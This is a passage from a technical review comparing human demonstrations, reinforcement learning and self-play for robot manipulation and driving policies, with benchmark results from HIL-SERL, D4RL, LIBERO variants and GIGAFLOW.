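Vecerik and colleagues adapted the method to robot arms in the same year. An arm's joint speeds vary continuously, so their version can't compare every possible action. Instead, one network estimates an action's return and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate. It has no large-margin loss, but the demonstrations stay in the replay buffer, where the steps that lead to a reward help the first network to value the steps before them.

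For each task, a person guided an arm by hand through 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each, which took 10 to 15 minutes. In simulation, the agent learned to insert a peg, a computer drive, a plastic clip and a cable. Cloning did poorly on all four tasks. The agent usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator, because the discount factor makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. On the clip task, it could learn from a single demonstration.

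Vecerik and colleagues also trained a physical arm to insert the clip. The arm learned faster with demonstrations and a simple reward for success than with a carefully designed reward for partial progress and no demonstrations. They ran this only twice, so the result is better evidence that the approach can work on hardware than that it works reliably.

### Corrections during practice

HIL-SERL, the human-in-the-loop system mentioned earlier, adds an operator's corrections to this method. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) first teleoperate the robot for about five minutes to collect images of success and failure, and train a classifier on these images to supply the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and supervises the robot as it practises.

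Half of each training batch comes from human demonstrations and corrections. The other half comes from the robot's recent practice, including the corrections made during it. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning. In the first five rows, the imitation policy was trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. In the Jenga task, where a robot whips a block out of a tower, corrections were impractical, so the imitation policy learned from 50 demonstrations, while HIL-SERL started from 30.

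| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds, imitation | Seconds, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
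| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | – | – |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 97%. The differences from imitation are far too large to be due to chance. HG-DAgger had a similar amount of human help, so the comparison is strong evidence that learning from rewards makes better use of that help on these tasks.

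Luo and colleagues' record of the gripper's positions during training suggests why. On the memory card task, the HIL-SERL policy's movements gradually concentrated into a funnel that narrows towards the slot, so it had learned to get back on course from many nearby positions. The imitation policy's movements stayed more spread out.

More demonstrations did not substitute for practice through reinforcement learning. When a robot had to flip an object in a pan, cloning succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. Reinforcement learning without any human guidance never succeeded on the three tasks where Luo and colleagues tested it. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% on the pan task, 48% on the memory card task and zero on the dashboard task.

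The robot therefore needed guidance to learn within these training times. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the same mixture on five real tasks, with 20 demonstrations followed by human corrections.

### Robot foundation models that learn from experience

HIL-SERL trains a separate small policy for each task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, so one model can attempt many tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence used rewards to improve a VLA. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of each target task.

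Their method, RECAP, repeats a cycle of practice and retraining. The robot attempts the task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct it. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, written as a negative number. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt gets a large penalty. The advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps is

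A = (rewards over those N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the network predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast. If the second prediction is 170, the advantage is −20. The advantage helps identify mistakes whose effects appear late. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that fails to fit a portafilter into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle much earlier.

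RECAP then trains the VLA to imitate all the data, good and bad, with an extra line of text that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is running, the line is always set to "positive". This resembles the goal relabelling used for play data, because a bad action becomes a correct example once it is labelled as bad. RECAP automatically marks human corrections as positive, which assumes that operators always correct the robot well.

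With practice, the robot completed more than twice as many espresso drinks and difficult laundry items per hour, and it failed about half as often. It made espresso for 13 hours in one run. Box assembly took two rounds of practice, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

Two laundry experiments used no corrections. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end it folded 50% more items per hour. In the other, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led it to fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and finding new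 solutions, but not for improving details such as speed, because an operator taking over disrupts the task and operators are inconsistent.

Physical Intelligence also developed a faster method for the most delicate part of a task. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the large model unchanged and train two small networks on a compact summary of its internal state. One network estimates returns. The other adjusts the movement ã that the large model proposes, and training minimises

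−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the summary together with the robot's own position. The second term keeps the adjusted movement a near the proposal. Suppose ã is 0 and the estimated return is −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1. The best compromise is a = 1/(1 + β), so the policy moves all the way to 1 if β is zero, halfway if β is 1, and a tenth of the way if β is 9. A strong constraint protects the robot from a bad estimate, but it also holds back a real improvement. In tests with an Ethernet plug, removing the constraint hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method.

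Operators recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each of four tasks. The robot then practised for 15 minutes to 5 hours, not counting resets and other overhead. Its success rate at driving in a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of its Ethernet plug insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done. The model trained on human corrections with DAgger succeeded about as often but remained much slower.

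HIL-SERL failed to learn this Ethernet task, even though it had scored 100% on Luo and colleagues' insertion tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to HIL-SERL choosing one action at a time. At 50 actions a second, an attempt takes hundreds of decisions, and a single reward at the end gives little information about any of them. The large model's proposals and action chunks make the problem easier.

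The robots' own experience can also train the next general model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that learned from demonstrations, videos of people and attempts by earlier policies, including those from RECAP training, with labels for qualities such as speed. Without further training for each task, π0.7 matched the specialised π∗0.6 models on laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster.

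It also folded laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded about as often as human operators who were folding with those arms for the first time. The operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, so the result is impressive, though matching them would have been harder if they had been allowed to practise.

Other developers are adopting the approach. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, again using a mix of demonstrations, corrections and autonomous attempts. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside users fine-tune its latest models on data from their own robots.

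### Starting point, constraint or correction

Human data seem hardest to replace as a starting point. All the large models described here learned from extensive human demonstrations before they practised, and an untrained arm would be very unlikely to make an espresso by chance. A single short task needs far fewer demonstrations. Vecerik and colleagues' agent needed only one to insert a clip, and a planner could probably have supplied it.

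Human data can act as a constraint that limits how far a policy moves from familiar behaviour while its estimates are still unreliable. Driving researchers similarly keep self-play close to human driving, partly so that the policy is predictable to other people. On a robot arm, the constraint is mostly for safety and faster learning, so any competent policy could serve as the reference, whatever its origin. The constraint should be loose enough for the robot to discover movements such as wiggling the Ethernet plug.

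The case for human corrections is weaker. They raised success on the dashboard task from 0% to 100%, but AutoSERL's automatic corrections did a similar job on short tasks, and π∗0.6 got better at folding laundry without them. People still judged whether π∗0.6 had succeeded and reset the scene between attempts. As robots practice more on their own, judging and resetting may take more human time than demonstrating does.

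## Benchmark datasets compared with conditions in deployment

The fourth premise of the case for human data is that benchmarks built on synthetic data are misleading about performance in deployment. A benchmark pairs a training dataset with a test of the resulting policy, and either can be misleading. Human data can help when the dataset is one that nobody could collect on a real machine, but not when the test differs from the job the machine will do.

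### Leftovers from online training

Early research on offline reinforcement learning mostly reused data from online reinforcement learning. In a typical task, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. Fu and colleagues included the usual kinds of dataset in D4RL, their 2020 collection:

- "Random" data come from a network with untrained weights.
- "Medium" data come from an agent whose training the researchers stopped early. They then ran it for a million steps.
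- "Medium-replay" data are the contents of that agent's replay buffer, so they include everything it tried on the way to its medium level of skill.

Replay data from a half-trained agent make an offline learning algorithm look better than it would in deployment. The replay buffer contains many different actions from similar positions, with good and bad results, so the learner has to guess the results of fewer untried actions. The agent is also the same kind of network as the learner, so the learner can in principle reproduce its behaviour exactly. Finally, the agent chose its actions from the current state alone, as most of the algorithms assume. A human operator who waits nine steps before pulling a drawer breaks that assumption, because the decision to pull depends on how long the operator has already waited.

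Simple baselines did well enough on these datasets that the tests couldn't distinguish them from new algorithms, according to earlier work that Fu and colleagues cite. Researchers also tuned their algorithms by running them in the test simulator. A developer who has only a dataset and a real robot can do very little tuning this way, so the published scores were too optimistic. D4RL reserves some tasks for tuning and others for the final score.

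### What D4RL added

Fu and colleagues chose further datasets for properties that they expected in practical applications:

- narrow data, such as recordings of a script that always acts the same way
- undirected data, recorded in pursuit of goals other than the one in the test
- rewards that arrive only on success
- behaviour that is far from optimal
- behaviour that the learner's network can't represent, or that depends on history or on things missing from the observation
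- realistic tasks, in simulators that robotics and driving researchers already used

| Domain | Task in the test | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a fixed point in a maze | A planner that heads for random points |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | A trained walking policy that follows the same kind of planner |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Make a simulated robot run or hop | Random, half-trained and expert agents |
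| Adroit | Hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball with a robot hand | 25 human demonstrations per task, a policy cloned from them, and an expert agent |
| FrankaKitchen | Put four kitchen objects into a requested state | Human demonstrations |
| Flow | Keep simulated traffic moving | The intelligent driver model, and random accelerations |
| CARLA | Drive a simulated car from camera images | Hand-written controllers |

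By the published counts, people produced about 310,000 of the nearly 39 million steps in this data, or 0.8%, not counting the copies of demonstrations in the cloned datasets. The four human Adroit datasets together contain only about 33,000 steps. The AntMaze datasets named "play" come from a controller, not a person, that the researchers sent to hand-picked points in the maze.

The next table gives scores on the Adroit tasks, scaled so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. It compares cloning with BCQ, described earlier, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its return estimates for actions missing from the dataset.

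| Task and data | Cloning | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 34.4 | 68.9 | 37.5 |
| Pen, expert agent | 85.1 | 114.9 | 107.0 |
| Hammer, human | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Hammer, expert agent | 125.6 | 107.2 | 86.7 |
| Door, human | 0.5 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| Door, expert agent | 34.9 | 99.0 | 101.5 |
| Ball, human | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ball, expert agent | 101.3 | 41.6 | 95.0 |

On three of the four tasks, every method learned very little from the human data, while training on the expert agent's data often brought a policy to expert level. But the expert datasets are roughly 90 to 150 times as large, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to the data's human origin and how much to having only 25 trajectories. The expert agent was also first trained to imitate human demonstrators, then improved with reinforcement learning.

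Other results in D4RL suggest that whether data comes from people matters less than the listed properties. On the human kitchen data, CQL completed about two of the four subtasks. In the largest ant maze, where none of the data came from people, most methods scored zero and the best scored 15.8. No method scored above 2 at driving through the simulated town, where the data came from a hand-written controller. D4RL is therefore good evidence that data from half-trained agents made offline learning look easier than it is, but weak evidence that fixing this requires human data, since controllers produced some of its hardest datasets.

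### From A to B and from B to C

The mazes are hard partly because the agent must stitch recordings together. For example, it may have to get from A to C using one recording from A to B and another from B to C.

Rewards matter most if the recordings diverge at the meeting point. Suppose that the trajectory from A continues through B to a dead end, D, while the other one goes from B to C and earns a reward of 1. Count each leg as one step and let γ be 0.9. The temporal-difference rule described earlier then gives

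Q(B, towards C) = 1

Q(B, towards D) = 0

Q(A, towards B) = 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9

The trajectory that began at A earned nothing, but its first step now has a value of 0.9 because the other recording contains a good way to continue from B. The policy therefore goes from A to B to C, a route that is not in the data. A cloned policy has one example of each turn at B, so it takes the dead end half the time.

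In the medium-sized ant maze, cloning never reached the goal, while CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the two datasets. CQL's advantage was much smaller in the kitchen, where it scored 51.0 to cloning's 47.5 on a dataset with no trajectory that completes the whole task. Paths through a flat maze cross often, but a robot arm with nine joints rarely returns to exactly the same position, so the algorithm has to estimate which positions are similar enough to connect two trajectories.

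### Data that a robot could safely produce

In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) criticize synthetic datasets for using data from random and half-trained policies. Such policies are unsafe on a physical robot, and training an agent halfway on the hardware already requires much of the practice that offline learning is supposed to avoid. The researchers expect real datasets to come from competent, safe policies and often to have been recorded for a related task.

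One test with a physical robot arm took more than 800 robot hours and 270 hours of human labour. It included 6,500 trajectories, about 3,000 for training and 3,500 for evaluation. The training data came from hand-written scripts, which did nearly as well as a human teleoperator. At sliding a heavy glass lid to a target, for example, the scripts averaged 0.82 and the teleoperator scored 0.83.

Zhou and colleagues compared cloning with three offline algorithms. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of an action outside the dataset. AWAC favours actions with high estimated returns but keeps the policy close to the data. MOReL learns to predict how the robot moves and trains a policy on those predictions. The table gives each method's score over 12 attempts in its best configuration. A score is the highest reward reached during an attempt, not a success rate.

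| Task | Cloning | IQL | AWAC | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Slide the lid | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Lift the lid | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Pick up and place the lid | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

IQL beat cloning at sliding and lifting, but cloning won on the hardest task. The offline algorithms had a clearer advantage when the test differed from the data. After the researchers removed every sliding trajectory that began in the middle of the table, cloning scored 0.76 when starting there and AWAC scored 0.83. When the target moved along a circle, a square or a figure 8, the cloned policy got stuck, while the offline algorithms mostly followed it.

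Adding data from other tasks raised some scores and lowered others. With data from all three lid tasks, MOReL's score for lifting rose from 0.68 to 0.90, but IQL's fell from 0.88 to 0.68 and cloning's from 0.82 to 0.61. IQL did better at picking and placing with data from the other two tasks (0.84) than with data from the task itself (0.60), apparently because it learned a better grasp from the sliding data.

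Zhou and colleagues are therefore asking for safe, nearly optimal data from related tasks. Human demonstrations would provide such data, but the researchers' scripts also provided it.

### Driving scored against a recording

Even a dataset of real human driving can produce a misleading benchmark if the test is open-loop. In an open-loop test, the policy receives a recorded scene and plans a path, and the score depends on how close that path is to what the human driver did. The car never follows the plan. A common measure is the average displacement error over T moments,

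ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

where p̂ₜ is the planned position and pₜ the recorded one. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes what it observes next.

Suppose the recorded driver overtook a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare. A planner that waits behind the cyclist might be 20 metres behind the recorded position after four seconds, with an average error of about 10 metres. A planner that follows the recorded path but 1.5 metres closer to the cyclist hits the cyclist, with an error of at most 1.5 metres. The second planner therefore scores far better on displacement error than the first.

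The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop tests penalize valid alternatives to what the human driver did. They also keep the policy in situations that the human driver got into, so its own small errors never build up, and other road users don't react to its plan. Closed-loop results, however, depend on the simulator's physics, the controller that turns a plan into steering, and chance. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests can't measure recovery from mistakes, which is a large part of what reinforcement learning is meant to improve.

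The model that scores best in open-loop tests can differ from the one that drives best in closed loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model VAD had the lowest average open-loop error, 0.89 metres, but UniAD drove best in closed loop, completing 47% of the scenarios. Open-loop scores were still somewhat informative, because the model with the highest error also drove worst.

Better open-loop measures narrow the gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on the open-loop NAVSIM benchmark and the closed-loop Bench2Drive. Earlier work had found no reliable relation between displacement error and closed-loop driving. NAVSIM's combined score, which also rates safety and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. That figure comes from only eight models, some of which ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Very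 cautious models did well on NAVSIM but lost points in closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes training and test losses as poor indicators of whether a robot arm's manipulation policy will succeed. The nut task in the robomimic study also showed this.

### Small changes to a standard test

Many robot policies trained on human demonstrations in LIBERO, the set of simulated arm tasks described earlier, succeed on the same tasks more than 90% of the time. Since 2025, researchers have changed one thing at a time in these tests to measure how each change affects the success rate. The table gives some of their results.

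| Change | Model | Standard test | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| Camera view | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% |
| Two objects swapped | π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% |
| A different task in a familiar scene | π0.5 | 96.9% | 0.75% |
| Robot hardware, middle severity | Eight models | 93.2% | 76.7% |
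| Robot hardware, highest severity | Eight models | 93.2% | 50.9% |

The first four rows come from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models under seven kinds of change. New lighting and backgrounds usually did less harm than a new camera view or starting pose. Rewording the instruction also did relatively little harm, because the models tended to ignore it. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues replaced a request for alphabet soup with one for tomato sauce, models still tended to go for the soup. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, cloning does not train a policy to use the instruction.

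*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's setup, such as its camera mounts, calibration and control rate. Moving the main camera lowered performance the most. Extra training on varied images made one model more robust to camera changes, but not to faults that leave the image the same, such as a miscalibrated arm. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) found that two models that both scored 95% on the standard test differed by 7.7 points when conditions varied, so the standard score no longer separates good policies from fragile ones.

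Newer models are more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model's score fell from 96.75% to 80.03% across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, none of which it had been trained on. But a different simulated benchmark can be much harder. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), π0.5 scored 96.9% on LIBERO and 41.4% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

These failures count against a simple version of the premise, because the policies learned from people and still failed under small changes. A model trained without demonstrations did better when the task changed in a familiar scene. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model on LIBERO by reinforcement learning alone. It scored 74.4% on the standard tasks, well below π0.5. With a different task in a familiar scene,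 its score fell only to 57.4%, while π0.5 fell to 0.75% and tended to carry out the task it had learned there. With swapped objects, the reasoning model scored 57.5%.

The two systems differ in more than their training data. The reasoning model is a large vision-language model that works through the task in words before each movement, and Tang and colleagues suggest that this reasoning may explain the difference in performance. π0.5 still performed better when only the wording of the instruction or the appearance of the objects changed. The comparison is strong evidence that human demonstrations don't guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence that they cause the fragility.

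### Trials on real robots

Success rates on physical robots are often far lower than those on LIBERO. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that on 11 tasks from RoboChallenge, a shared real-robot test, π0.5 succeeded 12.7% of the time and StarVLA-α 33.6%. On *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), another real-robot benchmark, an imitation policy called ACT succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones. These tasks differ from LIBERO's, so the figures don't measure how much a policy's success rate drops between simulation and a physical robot.

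*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) measured that loss directly. Hickok built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and its surroundings, then ran the same policies in the simulator and on the real arm, with the objects in matching positions. The training data came from a person teleoperating the simulated arm. The best system combined the language model GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5, one of the trained policies, which did the grasping.

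| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The five systems scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than in the real world, but their ranking was the same. With 45 trials per system, that ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Some of the gap has mundane causes. For example, the real plastic bin was lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

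Simulators can also underestimate how well a policy works in reality. *X2Real* (2026) tested a policy trained only on real data, which succeeded in every real attempt at one task but in 80% of simulated attempts. Some of the gap between simulation and reality may therefore depend on where the policy trained. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, but only 0.74 when tasks that need precision were included.

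A test on real hardware can also mislead if it is too narrow, or if the evaluators know which policy they are watching. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran pairs of policies on tasks they chose, without knowing which policy was which. To produce a reference ranking, they also ran all seven policies on every task, for 4,284 attempts in total. The blind comparisons matched this ranking better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, but they had some advantage because they came from the same scenes as the reference. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks fixed but has three people score each attempt on real hardware blind, and uses hidden layouts to catch policies tuned to the published ones.

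Simulation seems least reliable for safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four matched settings and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates, but 0.09 for rates of safety violations, such as knocking over an object on the way to a drawer. A developer could use such a simulator to choose the most capable policy, but would still need real trials to measure how often that policy does damage.

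## Driving: human logs, self-play and mixtures of the two

Driving is the strongest case for using at least some human data, because other road users predict what a car will do from what drivers usually do. An odd manoeuvre can therefore cause a crash, even if a road full of identical cars would handle it smoothly. A robot arm, by contrast, can hang up a wrench in an odd way without bothering anyone.

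### Conventions among copies

In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of the method's successes, including chess and Go, are in variants of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that does well against the best possible opponent does at least as well against any other, so the agent doesn't need to know how people play.

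Driving is different, because both drivers lose in a crash. Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and score 1 each. Otherwise they crash and score −1. If every copy of a policy keeps left with probability q, the average score in self-play is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2q(1 − q) = (1 − 2q)²

Among people who always keep right, the same policy scores

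(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Self-play pushes q towards 0 or 1, and both values give a perfect score of 1 among copies. Among people, q = 0 also scores 1, but q = 1 scores −1, which means a crash every time. More practice against copies can't reveal this difference, because the self-play score is the square of the score among people.

A programmer can stop an agent from driving on the wrong side of the road by penalising it. It is harder to write rules for customs such as how small a gap is acceptable, or who goes first when a lane closes. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can settle on effective but "alien" conventions. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play agents develop signals that work among themselves but not with human partners.

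### Imitation of recorded drivers

Human driving logs contain the customs drivers follow, so the direct approach is to copy the recorded driving. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo reported in *ChauffeurNet* that plain cloning from 30 million examples couldn't handle complex traffic. They altered recorded drives to create collisions and departures from the road, and added losses that penalised both. The resulting policy could drive a real car.

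Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, measured where imitation fails, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second scenes. A separate network ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. A policy cloned from all the training data collided or left the road in 4.4% of ordinary test scenes and 9.7% of the hardest 1%.

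To fix this, they added a reward to the cloning objective. The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and a metre inside the road edge, and becomes negative when it gets closer. It doesn't cover courtesy, comfort or progress, which the policy has to learn from the logs. The table compares this mixture with three other methods, all trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in simulation and trains it to be hard to distinguish from the recorded drivers.

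| Method | Failures, all scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Distance along route, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3.6% | 5.8% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 2.5% | 4.2% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5.6% | 4.3% | 71% |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 2.6% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the mixture failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than behavior cloning. Across all scenes it was about level with closed-loop imitation, so the reward mainly helped where the logs have few examples. Some of the mixture's extra safety may come from driving shorter distances. The policy trained with reinforcement learning alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, and it covered less than three-quarters of the distance the human drove. But its reward didn't include progress, so its results are weak evidence about what a better reward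 could achieve without human data.

The other road users in these tests repeated their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues inspected 40 failures by the mixture and found that in 15 of them, a recorded vehicle drove into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. The same was true of only 6 of 40 failures by closed-loop imitation. The test therefore penalizes any policy that drives safely but differently from the log.

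### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres without a human driver

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called GIGAFLOW to test large-scale self-play. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network controls every road user, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. GIGAFLOW simulated 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years, of driving in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres, a full run would cost under $8,000.

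The agents start at random positions on synthetic maps and drive to random destinations. Their reward has nine terms:

- reaching waypoints and the destination
- avoiding collisions
- staying on the road
- limiting acceleration and jerk
- keeping to the lane, in the right direction
- moving forward
- avoiding reverse
- stopping at red lights
- losing as little time as possible

The weights vary randomly between agents, and each agent receives its own weights as an input. The same network can therefore drive cautiously or aggressively, and an agent can't count on others to be careful.

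Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also deliberately make some agents drive badly. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. As the policy improves, most of its experience becomes routine, so training discards up to 80% of samples, removing those whose outcomes were close to the network's predictions. This is a practical way to address the problem Liu and Feng described, in which the few critical moments are lost among ordinary driving.

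The policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without training on any of them: CARLA, a driving simulator with hand-designed hazards, and nuPlan and Waymax, which start from recorded real traffic. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault, and they attributed most of the rest to simulated cars that swerved into it or to scenes that began with a collision under way.

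This result shows that good driving on these benchmarks does not require human demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about driving among people, because variants of the intelligent driver model set the other cars' speeds in nuPlan and Waymax, although the cars in Waymax followed the paths of real drivers. The policy also received a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds instead of camera images.

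In the paper's test in the GIGAFLOW simulator, the policy averaged 17.5 years, or 3 million kilometres, of driving between incidents. Every other road user was a copy of the same policy set to prioritise safety, so the result shows only that the copies drive compatibly with one another. Copies that always kept left would also do so, even if they would be unsafe among human drivers who keep right.

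GIGAFLOW uses no human trajectories, but it uses a lot of human knowledge about driving. Engineers put lanes, directions of travel and traffic lights into the reward. They also limited red lights to ten seconds in training, because an agent that discounts future rewards might learn to run a longer one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues cite its nine individually tuned terms as an example of laborious reward engineering. Nine terms is a small number for a whole driving policy, but by choosing and balancing them, engineers supply some of what human data would otherwise provide.

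### Who gives way in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried an approach similar to GIGAFLOW's on a detailed map of Tartu, an Estonian city where they hope to run a self-driving car. Their main policy scored between 17 and 29 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW had scored between 92 and 99. Their policy had a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW and less than 1% as much driving experience, so its low scores are not a fair test of GIGAFLOW.

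The clearest example is right of way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way, whereas human drivers would expect the car on the side road to stop at the line and let the other go first. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had found a way to avoid each other that had almost nothing to do with the traffic rules.

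When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped 39% of the time. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually drove behind them, but in 15% of cases it cut across in front.

The reward had no term for giving way at stop lines or to waiting pedestrians, so these results don't rule out learning either behaviour through self-play. A suitable penalty might correct how the cars behave at crosswalks. But Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded properly, and they suggest using human data for such behaviour.

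Rules that are easy to write can also fail. The training program penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the incoming lane. In 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training program, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

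### From object lists to cameras

A car on the road has to work from sensors, and self-play from images is slow because each decision requires a large network. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, get around this in three steps:

1. They train a small teacher policy by self-play for 25 billion steps. The teacher receives exact positions and speeds, as in GIGAFLOW.
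2. They train a larger student policy that receives simple computer-drawn images, in which cars are boxes and lanes are strips. The student controls every car in the scene, and the teacher demonstrates what to do from wherever the student ends up. This is DAgger with a program in place of the human expert.
3. They pair real camera images with drawings of the same scenes, and adjust only the part of the student that processes images, so that a photograph leads to the same internal description as the matching drawing.

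In a photorealistic simulator called HUGSIM, the researchers compared the student with the same network cloned from human driving. The self-play version scored 38.5 and the cloned version 35.7. A simpler network that plans only one path scored 33.2 with self-play and 20.7 with cloning. But on the most extreme scenes, the cloned version of the stronger network scored higher, at 32.5 to 21.6. Rowe and colleagues explain that it drove fast enough to outrun the cars trying to hit it, while the self-play version gave way and got stuck. Across all scenes, the cloned version collided at an average of 5.3 metres a second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play version.

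On NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that also tests recovery from displaced starting positions, the self-play version again beat its cloned counterpart, by 50.1 to 48.3. A model trained on human trajectories plus selected examples of recovery scored 54.7. So for driving from camera images, self-play can compete with human demonstrations, but it doesn't clearly beat the best use of them.

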